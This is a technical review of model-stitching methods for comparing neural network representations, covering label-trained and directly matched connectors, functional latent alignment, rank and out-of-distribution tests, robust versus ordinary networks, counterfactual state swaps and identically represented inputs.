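For connectors trained on labels, most AUROC values were close to 1, even though relative accuracy was mostly excellent. The exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. In transformers and the last blocks of the ResNets, even corresponding layers often gave out-of-distribution activations. Direct matching gave out-of-distribution activations only where accuracy was low.

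Balogh and Jelasity ruled out resizing as the cause of the out-of-distribution activations. Distant layers in a standard ResNet have grids of different sizes, so the connector has to resize them. They tested a custom ResNet whose grids stay the same size throughout. Distant layers still stitched well under label training, and the activations were still out of distribution.

The test is computationally demanding. The whole study used about 40,000 connectors, 130 detectors and more than 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. It covers only CIFAR-10, which Balogh and Jelasity chose because such detectors are known to work well on it.

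### From "out of distribution" to "compensation"

Some layers stitched to themselves also drifted out of distribution, although their connectors had started at the identity. The detector flagged these stitches even though both sides were the same, so an AUROC near 1 describes the behaviour of one connector and doesn't show whether the two representations match. Label training can change even a perfect connector, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the true class rises towards 1. An accurate stitch from direct matching is still good evidence that the same two layers match, whatever the label-trained connector does.

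An AUROC near 1 is also a poor measure of the size of the difference. Suppose a connector shifts each of 1,000 independent activation values by a fifth of its standard deviation. A detector that looked at one value would have an AUROC of about 0.56, but one that combined all 1,000 optimally would exceed 0.9999. Balogh and Jelasity's detectors were not trained on connector outputs, so they are probably less sensitive. Still, a detector can completely separate connector outputs from the receiver's usual activations even when each value looks normal on its own.

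The late layers may not respond to everything that a detector picks up. Balogh and Jelasity first tried smaller detectors, with only as many layers as the receiver has after the cut. These classified activations well but were very poor at detecting unfamiliar ones at deep layers, probably, they thought, because they lacked capacity. The late layers may be just as insensitive to the difference and so process the activations in their usual way. But a connector could also exploit a network that can't recognise unfamiliar activations, so the result is consistent with either normal processing or exploitation by the connector.

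Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet to itself with a connector that started as the identity. They then trained the connector to keep the network's accuracy while lowering the CKA between its output and the original activations. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between matched layers of different ResNets, yet accuracy hardly changed. The late layers can therefore tolerate a large drop in CKA, and a low value doesn't by itself show that two networks are incompatible. The experiment doesn't show whether the late layers processed the altered activations in the usual way or reached the same accuracy by another route.

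The detector can also miss compensation because it compares two collections of activations without tracking which image produced which. In Smith and colleagues' shifted-label case, a connector could turn the activations of a 7 into typical activations of an 8. The AUROC would be 0.5, although the stitched network would disagree with the receiver on nearly every digit. Similarly, a connector given only the background colour could output typical activations for the digit that goes with each colour. These would also be in distribution, even though the two networks use different features.

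### Direct matching as the standard

Direct matching avoids this problem because it compares the connector's output with the receiver's activations for the same image. Balogh and Jelasity recommend it as a compromise between purely geometric and purely functional measures. It fits the connector to the activations, and the stitched network's accuracy shows whether the fit is good enough to be useful.

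They supported the recommendation by testing whether similarity scores follow differences in the accuracy of a linear probe. In one test they removed more and more directions from a layer's activations, and in another they compared layers from different depths and different networks. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), the accuracy score from direct matching had rank correlations with the probe differences of 0.86 to 0.92 in the first test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the second. The distance that remains after direct matching was less dependable. It was better than the accuracy score at finding corresponding layers on CIFAR-10, but in the second test it had no significant correlation for ImageNet ResNets. Probe accuracy measures usable information, so a score that follows it closely may still miss a difference in features.

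The main objection to direct matching is that it misses matches that other methods find. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed under direct matching at several layers where soft-label training succeeded, although direct matching did fairly well on a run of early and middle blocks of ResNet-20 and on almost every layer of their ten-layer network. Between two CelebA networks, it kept at least 98.7% of the receiver's accuracy at every layer. When they stitched an ImageNet network into a CelebA network, it kept 93.45% at its worst layer, compared with 98.42% under soft labels. Guessing alone would keep 87.63%, so direct matching covered just under half of the distance from guessing to the receiver's accuracy, and soft labels covered 87%.

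The usual explanation is that least squares treats all directions alike, whether or not the late layers use them. Csiszárik and colleagues found some support for this when they limited connectors to a few directions (a rank of 4, 8 or 16). Connectors trained on soft labels did better than least-squares connectors of the same rank, so the directions in which activations vary most don't necessarily carry the information those layers need.

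They also tried to improve direct matching by giving some activation values more weight in the fit. Weights based on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each value affects the output, gave no consistent improvement. Giving larger activation values more weight markedly improved results on the ten-layer network. The gradient result is surprising if ignored directions are the whole problem, but there are two possible explanations. The weights apply to individual neurons, so they may miss an important direction that combines many. The errors of a poor fit may also be too large for gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes.

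Some reported failures may come from how researchers did the fit. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, argued that Balogh and Jelasity's version of direct matching was at an unfair disadvantage. It used only 100 images, which is few for a layer with 512 channels, and it didn't update the running averages that batch normalisation uses to rescale each channel. Athanasiadis and colleagues fitted the same objective on the full training set and updated those averages. But a small sample can't explain the collapses that Csiszárik and colleagues saw, because they used activations from all the training data.

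Direct matching can also accept false matches. If a sender passes on only the class, the best-fitting connector outputs the receiver's average activations for that class, and the remaining error is the variation within each class. In a layer where differences between classes make up 70% of the variation, this connector can account for 70% of it with no other information about the image. The share may be close to 100% in deep layers, which tend to group images tightly by class. This may be why the sender trained on planted pixel patterns looked so similar to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at deep layers, even under direct matching.

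A class-average baseline would help. It replaces the receiver's activations for each image with the average for that image's class, which gives the error of a connector that transmits only the class. A connector whose error is no lower shows only that the sender separates the classes.

### Functional latent alignment

Direct matching compares activations at the cut, while soft-label matching compares probabilities at the output. Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed an objective between the two, called functional latent alignment, which compares activations at the cut and at every later layer except the output. (*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* is a revised version of their paper.) Let $a_l(x)$ be the receiver's own activations at layer $l$, and $\tilde a_l(x)$ the stitched network's activations at the same layer. With the cut at layer $j$ and the last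 layer before the output at $p$, the connector solves

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l=j}^{p} C_l\, \frac{\|\tilde a_l(x) - a_l(x)\|}{\|a_l(x)\|}.$$

The weights $C_l$ are nonnegative, sum to 1, and are equal by default. The $l=j$ term is direct matching up to scale. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations stops layers with large values from dominating the sum. The objective needs no labels, and training still changes only the connector.

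A small example shows what the later terms add. Suppose the receiver's activations at the cut are (3, 4) and its next layer passes on only the first number. One connector outputs (3, 3) and another outputs (2, 4). Both are off by 1, a relative error of 0.2, so direct matching rates them equally. At the next layer, the first connector's error is zero, because that layer drops the second number, and the second connector's error is 1/3. With a weight of 1/2 on each layer, the total errors are 0.10 and 0.27, so functional latent alignment rates the first connector higher.

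Athanasiadis and colleagues left out the output layer so that the connector couldn't exploit irregularities in the receiver's decision boundary. The separation is incomplete because the output layer is a linear function of the last term in the sum. A connector that matches the activations there will also closely match the outputs, including the receiver's mistakes.

In one experiment, they trained connectors on only some of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on all ten. If the training images are all aeroplanes, a label-trained connector can succeed by making the receiver output "aeroplane" every time. When the sender came from a different task, performance dropped for all methods, but it dropped more for hard and soft labels than for the two methods that match activations, and functional latent alignment did best. When both networks had trained on CIFAR-10, functional latent alignment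 was ahead only in the single-class case. With more classes, it did about as well as soft labels and direct matching, and hard labels were consistently worse.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also repeated the test of stitching distant layers together. Deep sender layers still stitched well into early receiver layers, but early layers did not stitch well into deep ones, even though the connector had not seen any labels. This asymmetry grew gradually as they added terms for later layers to the objective. They concluded that it is a property of the networks and not a by-product of training on the task, so a high score between distant layers isn't necessarily a mistake. When they averaged the scores from the two directions, they correctly identified the matching layers within a network.

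Their conclusion weakens Balogh and Jelasity's argument from distant layers but doesn't settle the question. The activations just before the output largely reflect the class, so matching them gives the connector much of the information that labels would. In the revised version of the paper, every objective that Athanasiadis and colleagues tried, including matching these activations, relied on planted cues under ordinary stitching.

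The relative errors in the formula can also be used to judge connectors trained in other ways. If the error is large at the cut but soon shrinks in later layers, the unfamiliar part of the activations was probably harmless. If it stays large through most of the late layers and the predicted class is still right, the stitched network is computing its answer in a different way. A small error just before the output is weak evidence, since any two networks that agree on the class may have similar activations there. Errors in the middle layers are more informative, and each layer can have its own class-average baseline.

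### Numerical rank

Smith and colleagues used a simpler measure, the numerical rank of the receiver's activations. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary by more than a negligible amount. They measured it on the output of the first receiver layer after the connector, so it reflects how the receiver's own weights transform the connector's output.

Smith and colleagues stitched several senders into the digit-shape network, including one that had also learned digit shape and one trained on images where colour and shape agree. Both stitched networks were more accurate than the receiver alone, but the ranks of their activations differed clearly when the cut was before the second or third residual block. Smith and colleagues take a difference in rank as additional evidence that the senders have learned different information. Equal ranks would show only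 that the activations have a similar degree of linear dependence, since two sets of activations can vary in the same number of directions even if the directions differ.

They use the measure cautiously, as supporting evidence. This caution is justified because, in their own results, stitching the digit-shape network to itself also changed the rank. A difference from the intact receiver is therefore a sign of incompatibility only if it is larger than the difference a self-stitch produces with the same training. Retraining the connector several times would show how much the rank varies by chance.

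Rank is most useful for the clustered noise, which has no corresponding images to give the receiver. Rank and the out-of-distribution detector need only activations. Smith and colleagues expected the noise to have a different rank inside the receiver from learned representations, and it did. The ten class centres can span at most ten directions, while the activations for real digits also vary with slant, thickness and the shape of each stroke. The small random scatter around the centres may also add to the rank, depending on the threshold below which a direction is treated as negligible.

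A different rank shows that the late layers are not receiving the kind of variation that real digits produce, even when accuracy is perfect. But rank can't identify the source of the activations. Noise sampled to match the receiver's own spread of activations within each class would have the right rank and could also pass the detector, even though it carries no information except the class.

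## Behaviour on shifted, adversarial and counterfactual inputs

A sender that transmits only the class can pass most tests on ordinary images, because the receiver's late layers need little else to answer correctly. Altered images are a harder test, because two networks that rely on different cues give the same answers while the cues agree but different answers when a researcher removes, reverses or disturbs a cue.

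### Why altered inputs carry more evidence

The standard ImageNet network and the stylised one, which leans towards shape, differ far more on stylised images than on ordinary photographs. Smith and colleagues report top-five accuracy on photographs of 92.86% for the standard network and 82.60% for the stylised one. On stylised images, where local texture is misleading, the standard network falls to 16.4%, while the stylised network still reaches 78.96%. Tested only on photographs, both networks would look competent, with the standard one somewhat better.

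When the standard network was the sender and the stylised one the receiver, the stitched network beat its receiver on ordinary photographs, but it would probably do far worse on stylised images. With the cut just before the output layer, the stitched network is the standard network with a new output layer, so its top-5 accuracy on stylised images should be closer to the standard network's 16% than to the receiver's 79%. Testing on stylised images would be a better check of whether the stitch kept the receiver's reliance on shape than testing on thousands of extra photographs.

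Changing the background colour of a digit can help show whether a stitched network has the receiver's function or follows colour. Suppose the stitched network answers "3" to a coloured picture of a 3, and a network with the receiver's function would do so 98% of the time. If the background is the colour associated with 3, a network that follows colour will almost always answer "3" too, so the answer favours neither explanation. If the background is the colour associated with 5, a network that follows colour might answer "3" only 1% of the time, so the answer favours the receiver's function by about 98 to 1.

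### Colour against shape

Smith and colleagues trained and scored the colour-into-shape stitch on images where each digit has its own background colour. A natural next test is to show the stitched network a 3 on the background that belongs to 5. The intact digit-shape network learned from digits on random backgrounds, so it should still answer "3" about 98% of the time. The stitched network should also answer "3" if it kept this function, and "5" if it relies on the background.

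Accuracy alone would miss part of the result because it does not distinguish between kinds of error. The invented counts below are for 1,000 images in which colour and shape always conflict.

| Network | Names the digit | Names the colour's class | Gives another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact receiver | 978 | 2 | 20 |
| Stitched network that follows shape | 965 | 5 | 30 |
| Stitched network that follows colour | 5 | 990 | 5 |
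| Stitched network that guesses | 100 | 100 | 800 |

The last row covers a network that fails only because the images are unfamiliar, which is probably why Smith and colleagues' colour-patch network did badly on patches with digits. Removing the colour, for instance by putting every digit on grey, could not separate the last two rows, because a network that follows colour would also have to guess. Reversing the cue separates them because a network that relies on colour would give one particular wrong answer.

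The result also depends on where the cut is. If the cut comes before the first block, the sender has done very little processing, and its activations probably still carry both the strokes and the colour. A connector trained on images where both cues predict the label can use either or mix them. The stitched model's answers on images where the cues conflict then show what the connector relies on, which may not be what the sender relies on.

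The baseline is the receiver stitched to itself, with a connector trained on the same images. In Smith and colleagues' VGG19 experiment, a self-stitch gained accuracy from backgrounds that matched the labels, which suggests that even the baseline might sometimes output the colour. If it does so on 300 of the 1,000 images, a stitch from a different sender that does so on 320 is barely distinguishable from the baseline, while one that does so on 990 is clearly different.

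A test of preserved behaviour should keep the conflicting images out of the connector's training data. If the connector were trained on them with the digit as the label, it would have to find shape in the sender's activations. A good score would then show only that usable information about shape had survived, even if the sender never used it. However, a connector trained on one kind of image may fail on another because it doesn't generalise. A self-stitch with the same training data shows how much of a failure to attribute to this.

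### The same robustness score with different failures

A researcher might require the stitched network to match the receiver's accuracy on altered images (its robustness score). A stricter requirement is that it give the same wrong answers as the receiver on the same images.

Suppose a test has 500 blurred images and 500 noisy ones. The receiver classifies 450 of the blurred images and 150 of the noisy ones correctly, while the stitched network classifies 150 of the blurred images and 450 of the noisy ones correctly. Both score 60%, so the robustness score is the same, but the stitched network is weak on the blurred images, where the receiver is strong. If their errors are unrelated within each half, both are right on 270 images and both are wrong on 70, which gives an error consistency of −0.38. Another stitched network with the same score might share 360 of the receiver's 400 errors, for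 an error consistency of 0.83.

If the stitched network fails on the same inputs as the original receiver, their scores match, but the example shows that their scores can also match when they fail on different inputs. A matching score may be enough for an engineer who needs a network that handles blur and noise on average, but it is weak evidence that the receiver's late layers work as they did before stitching.

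### Stitching robust and ordinary networks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to such examples by generating them during training and training the network on them with their correct labels. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack.

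*On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) uses stitching to compare adversarially robust networks with ordinary ones. Its main experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Two robust networks had clean accuracies of 84.59% and 80.24% and robust accuracies of 56.66% and 52.07%. Two ordinary networks had clean accuracies of 90.67% and 93.66%, and both had a robust accuracy of 0%.

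They stitched the networks at corresponding blocks and trained the connectors on true labels, first with clean images only. They then repeated the experiment with adversarial training of the connector, minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(h(x),y) \;+\; \alpha\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(h(x+\delta),y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $\delta$ is the worst change to the image that the attack may make. They tried $\alpha = 1$, which trains on attacked images only, and $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives clean images equal weight.

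| Sender and receiver | Connector trained on clean images | Connector trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| Robust into robust | Accuracy as good as the parents' or better; robustness lost at cuts in the first half | Accuracy and robustness both kept |
| Ordinary into robust | Accuracy between the parents'; robustness gone after the first few layers | Some robustness kept at the first few cuts, none in general after that |
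| Robust into ordinary | Accuracy between the parents'; sender's robustness kept only at the last cuts | Sender's robustness kept at the last cuts; poor match in the first half |

Every pair of networks was compatible at every layer when judged by clean accuracy. When judged by robust accuracy, robust networks matched each other if the connector had adversarial training, but robust and ordinary networks generally didn't match. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that similarity is ill-defined without specifying a particular function. They found the largest difference in the middle of the network, after the early processing of the image and before the late layers that sort images by class. Their supplementary experiments with other image classifiers and datasets gave similar patterns.

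A stitched network can lose robustness because of its connector. One study stitched a robust network to itself using a connector trained on clean images. Clean accuracy rose above the original network's at almost every cut, while robust accuracy fell considerably. Starting the connector at the identity gave very similar results, and training it adversarially reduced the changes but did not remove them. Since both halves came from the same network, the connector must have caused the changes. A fall in robust accuracy is therefore evidence of a mismatch only if it exceeds the fall in a self-stitch trained in the same way.

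A gain in robust accuracy can be misleading. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched two ordinary networks and trained the connector on attacked images only, robust accuracy rose above zero, but the stitched network assigned most images to one class. A network that classifies every CIFAR-10 image as a frog has 10% robust accuracy, because it is right on 10% of the images and no attack can change its prediction. Both original networks had 0%. When training weighted clean and attacked images equally ($\alpha = 0.5$), the stitched network regained its clean accuracy at the later cuts, but its robust accuracy stayed close to zero. Studies that use robust accuracy as a criterion should also report clean accuracy and the share of images in the most common predicted class.

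In the first version of their paper, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined ordinary networks and trained the connector on attacked images. With both hard and soft labels, the joined network gained robust accuracy that neither parent had, but lost clean accuracy. Direct matching and functional latent alignment mostly gave smooth transitions between the two parents' scores. With an ordinary sender and a robust receiver, however, both methods fell to chance just before the output layer.

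The choice of criterion matters most at the last cuts when the sender is robust and the receiver is ordinary. Balogh and Jelasity count these stitches as successes because they define functional similarity as resemblance to either parent, and the stitched network keeps the sender's properties. But the stitched network has a robust accuracy near 50%, while the receiver's is 0%. The stitch therefore fails if the criterion is preserving the receiver's behaviour, although most engineers would welcome the added robustness.

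Balogh and Jelasity attribute the success of these late cuts to clustering, as Smith and colleagues later did for their false matches. They supported this by stitching CIFAR-10 networks to a network that reads house numbers. When they trained the connector on the sender's dataset, replacing the last few layers hardly affected accuracy on the sender's task. The late layers seem to act as a general classifier, so successful stitching there is weak evidence that the two networks use the same features.

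Others have made stronger claims, including that robust networks converge so closely that one can mimic the behaviour of any other. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) argues that the supporting experiments focused on similarity between representations, and that comparing predictions is a more direct test. The same objection applies to stitched networks compared only by a robustness score. The revised version of Athanasiadis and colleagues' paper re-examines robust and ordinary networks using the training inputs described in the next section, and finds differences that ordinary stitching misses.

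### Which network to attack

Balogh and Jelasity measured robust accuracy by attacking each stitched network directly, and Athanasiadis and colleagues also generated their attacks on the stitched network. This is the right way to measure a stitched network's robustness because the attack can exploit weak points in the connector as well as in the parents' layers.

Attacking the stitched network and the receiver directly does not allow a fair comparison of their failures, because the attack alters the picture differently for each. Both may misclassify the same photograph of a cat for unrelated reasons. To compare their answers, a researcher needs to give both networks the same altered picture.

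One option is to generate adversarial images against the receiver and run both the receiver and the stitched network on them. If the receiver misclassifies a cat as a dog and the stitched network does too, they share a specific weakness. Top-1 agreement and the share of matching wrong answers can both measure this. Error consistency doesn't work if the receiver is an ordinary network, because the attack then makes it wrong on every image and kappa is zero whatever the stitched network does. High accuracy for the stitched network on these images isn't evidence that it is robust, because the attack targeted the receiver.

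Adversarial images made by attacking the sender show which of its weaknesses the stitched network has inherited. If the sender and the stitched network give the same wrong answer to an image, the weakness probably lies in the sender's early layers, which the two share. A useful baseline is how often the intact sender and the intact receiver give the same wrong answer to these images.

The sender may also lose robustness before its activations reach the connector. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different portions of image classifiers with and without adversarial examples. They found that vulnerability was associated with the early layers, which extract simple features, and that retraining the late layers was not enough to make a network robust. A connector is far less flexible than a full set of late layers, so it is unlikely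 to repair the activations of a sender trained without adversarial examples. Low robust accuracy would then reflect a real difference between the sender and the receiver, but it would not show that the connector was compensating.

The evidence about early layers is mixed. Balogh and Jelasity recovered some robustness with the first few layers of an ordinary sender, which suggests those layers still pass on some of the features that a robust receiver uses. They also cite work that found similar early-layer representations for attacked and clean images, even in ordinary networks. The two findings are compatible if the early layers introduce a small disturbance that later layers amplify. To check a particular sender, one can train a small classifier on its activations at the cut, using attacked images. If that classifier can't resist attacks either, the problem is in the sender.

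To save time, Balogh and Jelasity used a reduced version of a standard set of attacks. On five robust networks, it gave robust accuracies 0.7 to 3.8 points higher than the full set. That difference is small compared with a fall from over 50% to near zero, but it could matter when two stitches differ by only a few points.

### Cues that neither network has learned

When a stitched network relies on background colour, the sender has at least been trained to use colour. Athanasiadis and colleagues instead tested a cue that neither network had been trained on, so any reliance on it had to come from the connector. They joined a sender trained on ten classes of low-resolution ImageNet pictures to a receiver trained on CIFAR-10, then trained the connector on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small added pixel pattern whose colour indicated the class.

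The pictures came in three versions. In the version that was easiest to exploit, the coloured pattern also appeared at a fixed location for each class. The second version kept the coloured patterns but not the fixed locations. The third, a control, replaced the patterns with random noise unrelated to the class.

Their measure, *excessive agreement*, compares the stitched network with the intact receiver on two sets of test pictures:

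$$\text{excessive agreement} = A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{permuted}}.$$

$A_{\text{matched}}$ is the average agreement probability when every picture carries its own class's pattern, and $A_{\text{permuted}}$ is the average when the patterns are permuted across classes, so that a picture of a cat might carry the ship pattern. If a stitched network has an agreement probability of 0.80 on matched pictures and 0.50 on permuted ones, its excessive agreement is the difference, 0.30. A network that ignored the patterns would have an excessive agreement of about zero.

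Permuting the patterns is a better control than deleting them, because the pictures stay equally unfamiliar and only the link between pattern and class changes. However, the right pattern raises the stitched network's agreement with the receiver and the wrong one lowers it, and the resulting score combines both effects. Agreement on pictures without patterns would probably lie in between, so the score may overstate how much the patterns raised agreement.

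Under ordinary stitching of the ResNet-18 networks, connectors exploited the patterns whatever the training objective, including direct matching and functional latent alignment, which use no labels. The effect weakened as the patterns became harder to use. On other architectures, connectors trained on soft or hard labels always exploited the patterns, and those trained to match activations usually did. The effect was much smaller when the sender was another CIFAR-10 network trained from a different random seed, presumably because its activations already contained what the connector needed.

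Direct matching learns a shortcut even though its only target is the receiver's activations. The receiver performs about as well with the patterns as without them, so its activations for a picture of a cat are much the same either way. But in the connector's training data, the pattern's colour predicts the class and therefore also predicts those activations. If the sender's early layers pass the colour on, a least-squares fit will give it some weight, especially where the sender's other features predict the receiver's activations poorly.

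Excessive agreement detects this kind of compensation directly, but a score near zero doesn't establish compatibility, because a stitched network that agreed with the receiver no more than chance on both sets of pictures would also score zero. Interpreting the score therefore also requires the agreement on the permuted or noise-only pictures. The measure covers only the cue that the researchers planted, so a connector could still rely on another regularity in the training images. Athanasiadis and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by training the connector on inputs that the sender represents identically, as the next section explains.

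### Swapping internal states

To alter inputs, a researcher must think of a cue and a way to change it. Another approach is to change the activations inside a running network and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. *Model Alignment Search* does this for pairs of networks. It calls the predicted behaviour counterfactual because it is what the network would have done if one internal quantity had been different and everything else the same.

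The main experiments use small sequence models trained to count. Each sequence shows between 1 and 20 objects and then a trigger, after which the model must produce one response per object and stop. Every trained network does this with more than 99.99% accuracy. Suppose the sender has just processed five objects and the receiver two. If the two networks hold the count in matching form, transferring the sender's count into the receiver should make the receiver give five responses.

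The method learns one matrix per network, a rotation with a scaling factor, that gathers the behaviourally relevant part of the network's internal state into a few dimensions. Let $h_s$ and $h_r$ be the states of the sender and the receiver, $Q_s$ and $Q_r$ their matrices, $I$ the identity matrix and $D$ a diagonal matrix with ones for the dimensions to swap and zeros elsewhere. For states of equal size, the altered state is

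$$h' = Q_r^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_r h_r + D\,Q_s h_s\big].$$

The receiver keeps its own values in every other dimension and continues from $h'$. Training adjusts the matrices so that swaps produce the predicted behaviour in both directions and between two runs of the same network. The final score is the share of held-out trials in which the network produces every predictable token correctly, reported for the worst-scoring direction.

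In the counting networks, the swaps worked with as few as four dimensions. Ordinary stitching, which in this paper trains the connector to make the receiver reproduce the sender's behaviour, was nearly perfect with a connector of rank 2. This gap is what one would expect if stitching were the easier test. A stitch replaces the receiver's whole state, so the connector needs only one workable state for each behaviour, and it can use activity in the sender that has no effect on the sender's own behaviour. A swap has to work alongside whatever else the receiver's state contains. The comparison covers a single counting task, so the exact numbers don't carry over to other networks.

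The method also separated networks that solve the same task differently. Recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one step to the next, aligned well with each other across random seeds. They aligned poorly with small transformers, which earlier work had found to recompute the count from the sequence at every step. Comparing outputs on ordinary sequences would not show this difference, since both kinds of network give the right number of responses. CKA also gave a fairly high similarity. In another test, researchers trained recurrent networks to round the count or to reduce it modulo 4, and could swap an internal number between runs of the same network. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, which suggests that the networks encode the number differently.

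Passive comparison can only use the internal states that real inputs produce. In the counting task, the count usually rises with sequence length, so a network might track either one and give the same answers. Swapping a count from a long sequence into a short one breaks that link without requiring a new kind of input. It also yields a specific prediction, such as five responses instead of two, which is much harder to match by chance than a high average accuracy.

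One weakness of the method is that training the matrices on behaviour leaves some room for compensation, although restricting them to rotations and requiring swaps to work in both directions reduce it. According to the paper, the swapped dimensions may also still contain irrelevant activity. Researchers must also decide which quantity to swap.

That choice matters for the colour and digit-shape networks. A swap that transfers only the class may well succeed at a late cut, because the colour network's "0" could replace the digit-shape network's "0" even though one came from a red background and the other from the strokes. Exposing the difference requires swapping shape while holding colour fixed. For example, a researcher could transfer the shape dimensions for a red 3 into a network that is processing a red 8. If both states come from the digit-shape network, the answer should change to "3".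 If the state for the red 3 comes from the colour network, at a cut where it no longer carries the strokes, it is the same as the state for a red 8, so the swap contains no information about which digit to output.

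## Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

A researcher can look for input changes that do not affect one network's activations, rather than choosing a cue to alter, and then test whether the other network is also unaffected.

### Invariances that natural images hide

A network has an invariance at a layer if two different inputs produce the same activations there. For example, a digit classifier that gives the same activations for a 3 on a red background and the same 3 on a green one is invariant to background colour at that layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that later layers can't recover a difference that an earlier layer discarded, so invariances never decrease with depth.

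Two networks can give the same output on every natural image and still ignore different features. Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, one for colour and one for stroke, and the two are equal in every natural image. One network outputs the colour number and the other outputs the stroke number, so their outputs match on every natural image. Their outputs would differ on an artificial image with a colour of 3 and a stroke of −1.

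Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, argue that an invariance is a claim about what happens when someone changes the input, which passive observation of natural data cannot establish. They therefore generate the inputs they need. An identically represented input for a real image $x$ is any $x'$ for which

$$\frac{\|f_{\text{early}}(x') - f_{\text{early}}(x)\|}{\|f_{\text{early}}(x)\|} \le \delta,$$

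where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. To find one, they start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent, with the network's weights frozen, until the activations nearly match those of $x$. Feather and colleagues call such inputs model metamers, after the physically different colours that look the same to people.

Nanda and colleagues then passed the generated images through a second network and used CKA to compare its activations with those for the real images. A high score means the second network shares the first one's invariances. The table gives results for pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, at the last layer before the output. Each cell has two values, one for images generated from each network. In the last row, the first value is for images generated from the ordinary network.

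| Pair | CKA between the networks on real images | Shared-invariance score | Same predicted class on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks, different seeds | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Two adversarially trained networks, different seeds | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
| One ordinary, one adversarially trained | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 14% and 56% |

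The two ordinary networks have the highest CKA on real images, but they agree on only about a third to a half of the generated ones. Shared invariance also tended to fall with depth in ordinary networks, but it stayed high throughout in adversarially trained ones.

### The forward-backward requirement

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the June 2026 revision of Athanasiadis and colleagues' paper, brings these inputs into stitching. Its starting point is a limit on every stitched network. If the sender's early layers give two inputs the same activations, everything after them must give the same result:

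$$f_{\text{early}}(x) = f_{\text{early}}(x') \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) = h(x').$$

When the sender cannot tell two inputs apart, the stitched network can match the receiver on both only if the receiver also responds to them in the same way. This is the *forward-backward compatibility* requirement. The forward part requires that a connector can make the sender's activations work in the receiver's late layers, which ordinary stitching already tests. The backward part requires that the receiver ignores the differences that the sender ignores.

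To test both, Athanasiadis and colleagues replace the connector's training images. For each real training image, they start from uniform noise and run 200 steps of gradient descent to bring the sender's activations at the cut close to those for the real image. They run the generated image through the intact receiver and use the resulting output probabilities or activations, depending on the training objective, as the connector's target. They score the connector on ordinary test images by agreement probability, the overlap between the two networks' outputs.

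The search made the activations match, so the connector receives almost the same activations as in ordinary stitching, and only the targets can change substantially. If the receiver shares the sender's invariances, it responds to the generated image much as it does to the real one, and the connector learns what it would in ordinary stitching. Otherwise the connector learns to reproduce responses that don't fit the real image, and its agreement on test images falls.

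In the two-number example, suppose the sender outputs colour and the receiver outputs stroke. On natural images, the best connector multiplies the sender's output by 1 and is always right. A generated image keeps the colour but has a random stroke, which we can assume averages zero and is unrelated to the colour. The best linear connector for generated images therefore multiplies by 0. On a natural image with both numbers equal to 3, the receiver outputs 3, but the stitched network with this connector outputs 0.

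When the mismatch is partial, the stitched network loses only part of the receiver's output. Suppose the receiver outputs the sum of colour and stroke. A connector trained on the natural images learns to multiply by 2, while one trained on the generated images learns to multiply by 1. On the same natural image, the receiver outputs 6, and the network stitched with the second connector outputs 3.

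Hard-label matching can't use the procedure because its target is the class of the original image. The sender's activations for the generated image are nearly the same as for the original, and the label is identical, so the connector's training problem barely changes. The receiver's early layers, which contain its invariances up to the cut, play no part in the training. Athanasiadis and colleagues instead use hard labels to check the generated images. If a connector trained on these images with hard labels does about as well as one trained on real images, the generated images have kept the class information that the sender passes on.

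They also checked the images by splitting one network in two and giving its halves different versions of a picture, one real and one generated. Under direct matching, the stitch was close to perfect in all cases. Under hard labels, the divergence was minimal on CIFAR-10 but noticeable on ImageNet-100 at the early or middle layers. They argue that this divergence can't explain their ImageNet-100 results, because similarity there mostly kept falling with depth, but the CIFAR-10 results are better supported.

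### One receiver and four senders

The main experiment uses one ResNet-18 receiver trained on CIFAR-10 and four senders that should be increasingly unlike it:

- the receiver itself (an identity stitch)
- a network with the same training but a different random seed
- a network trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels, and then given a classifier trained on labels
- the network trained on pictures with planted pixel patterns, which relies on the patterns' colour

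Athanasiadis and colleagues cut the networks at nine places and averaged each result over three runs. They trained and tested the connector for the last sender on pictures with the patterns, so that each network had access to the cue it had learned.

Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four senders, under every training objective. Under the new procedure, agreement for the pixel-pattern sender quickly fell to chance. Agreement stayed higher for the other senders, and the curves dropped more sharply with each sender in the order listed. Soft labels and functional latent alignment gave similar scores, while direct matching consistently scored lower. Hard labels gave about the same result as in ordinary stitching, as expected.

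The collapse for the pixel-pattern sender makes sense because, at a deep cut, its activations carry the pattern's colour and probably little else about the picture. The search can then produce an image that has the colour associated with cats but contains no cat. The receiver has never used the pattern, so its response depends on whatever else is in the image, and the connector cannot learn that this colour should lead to "cat".

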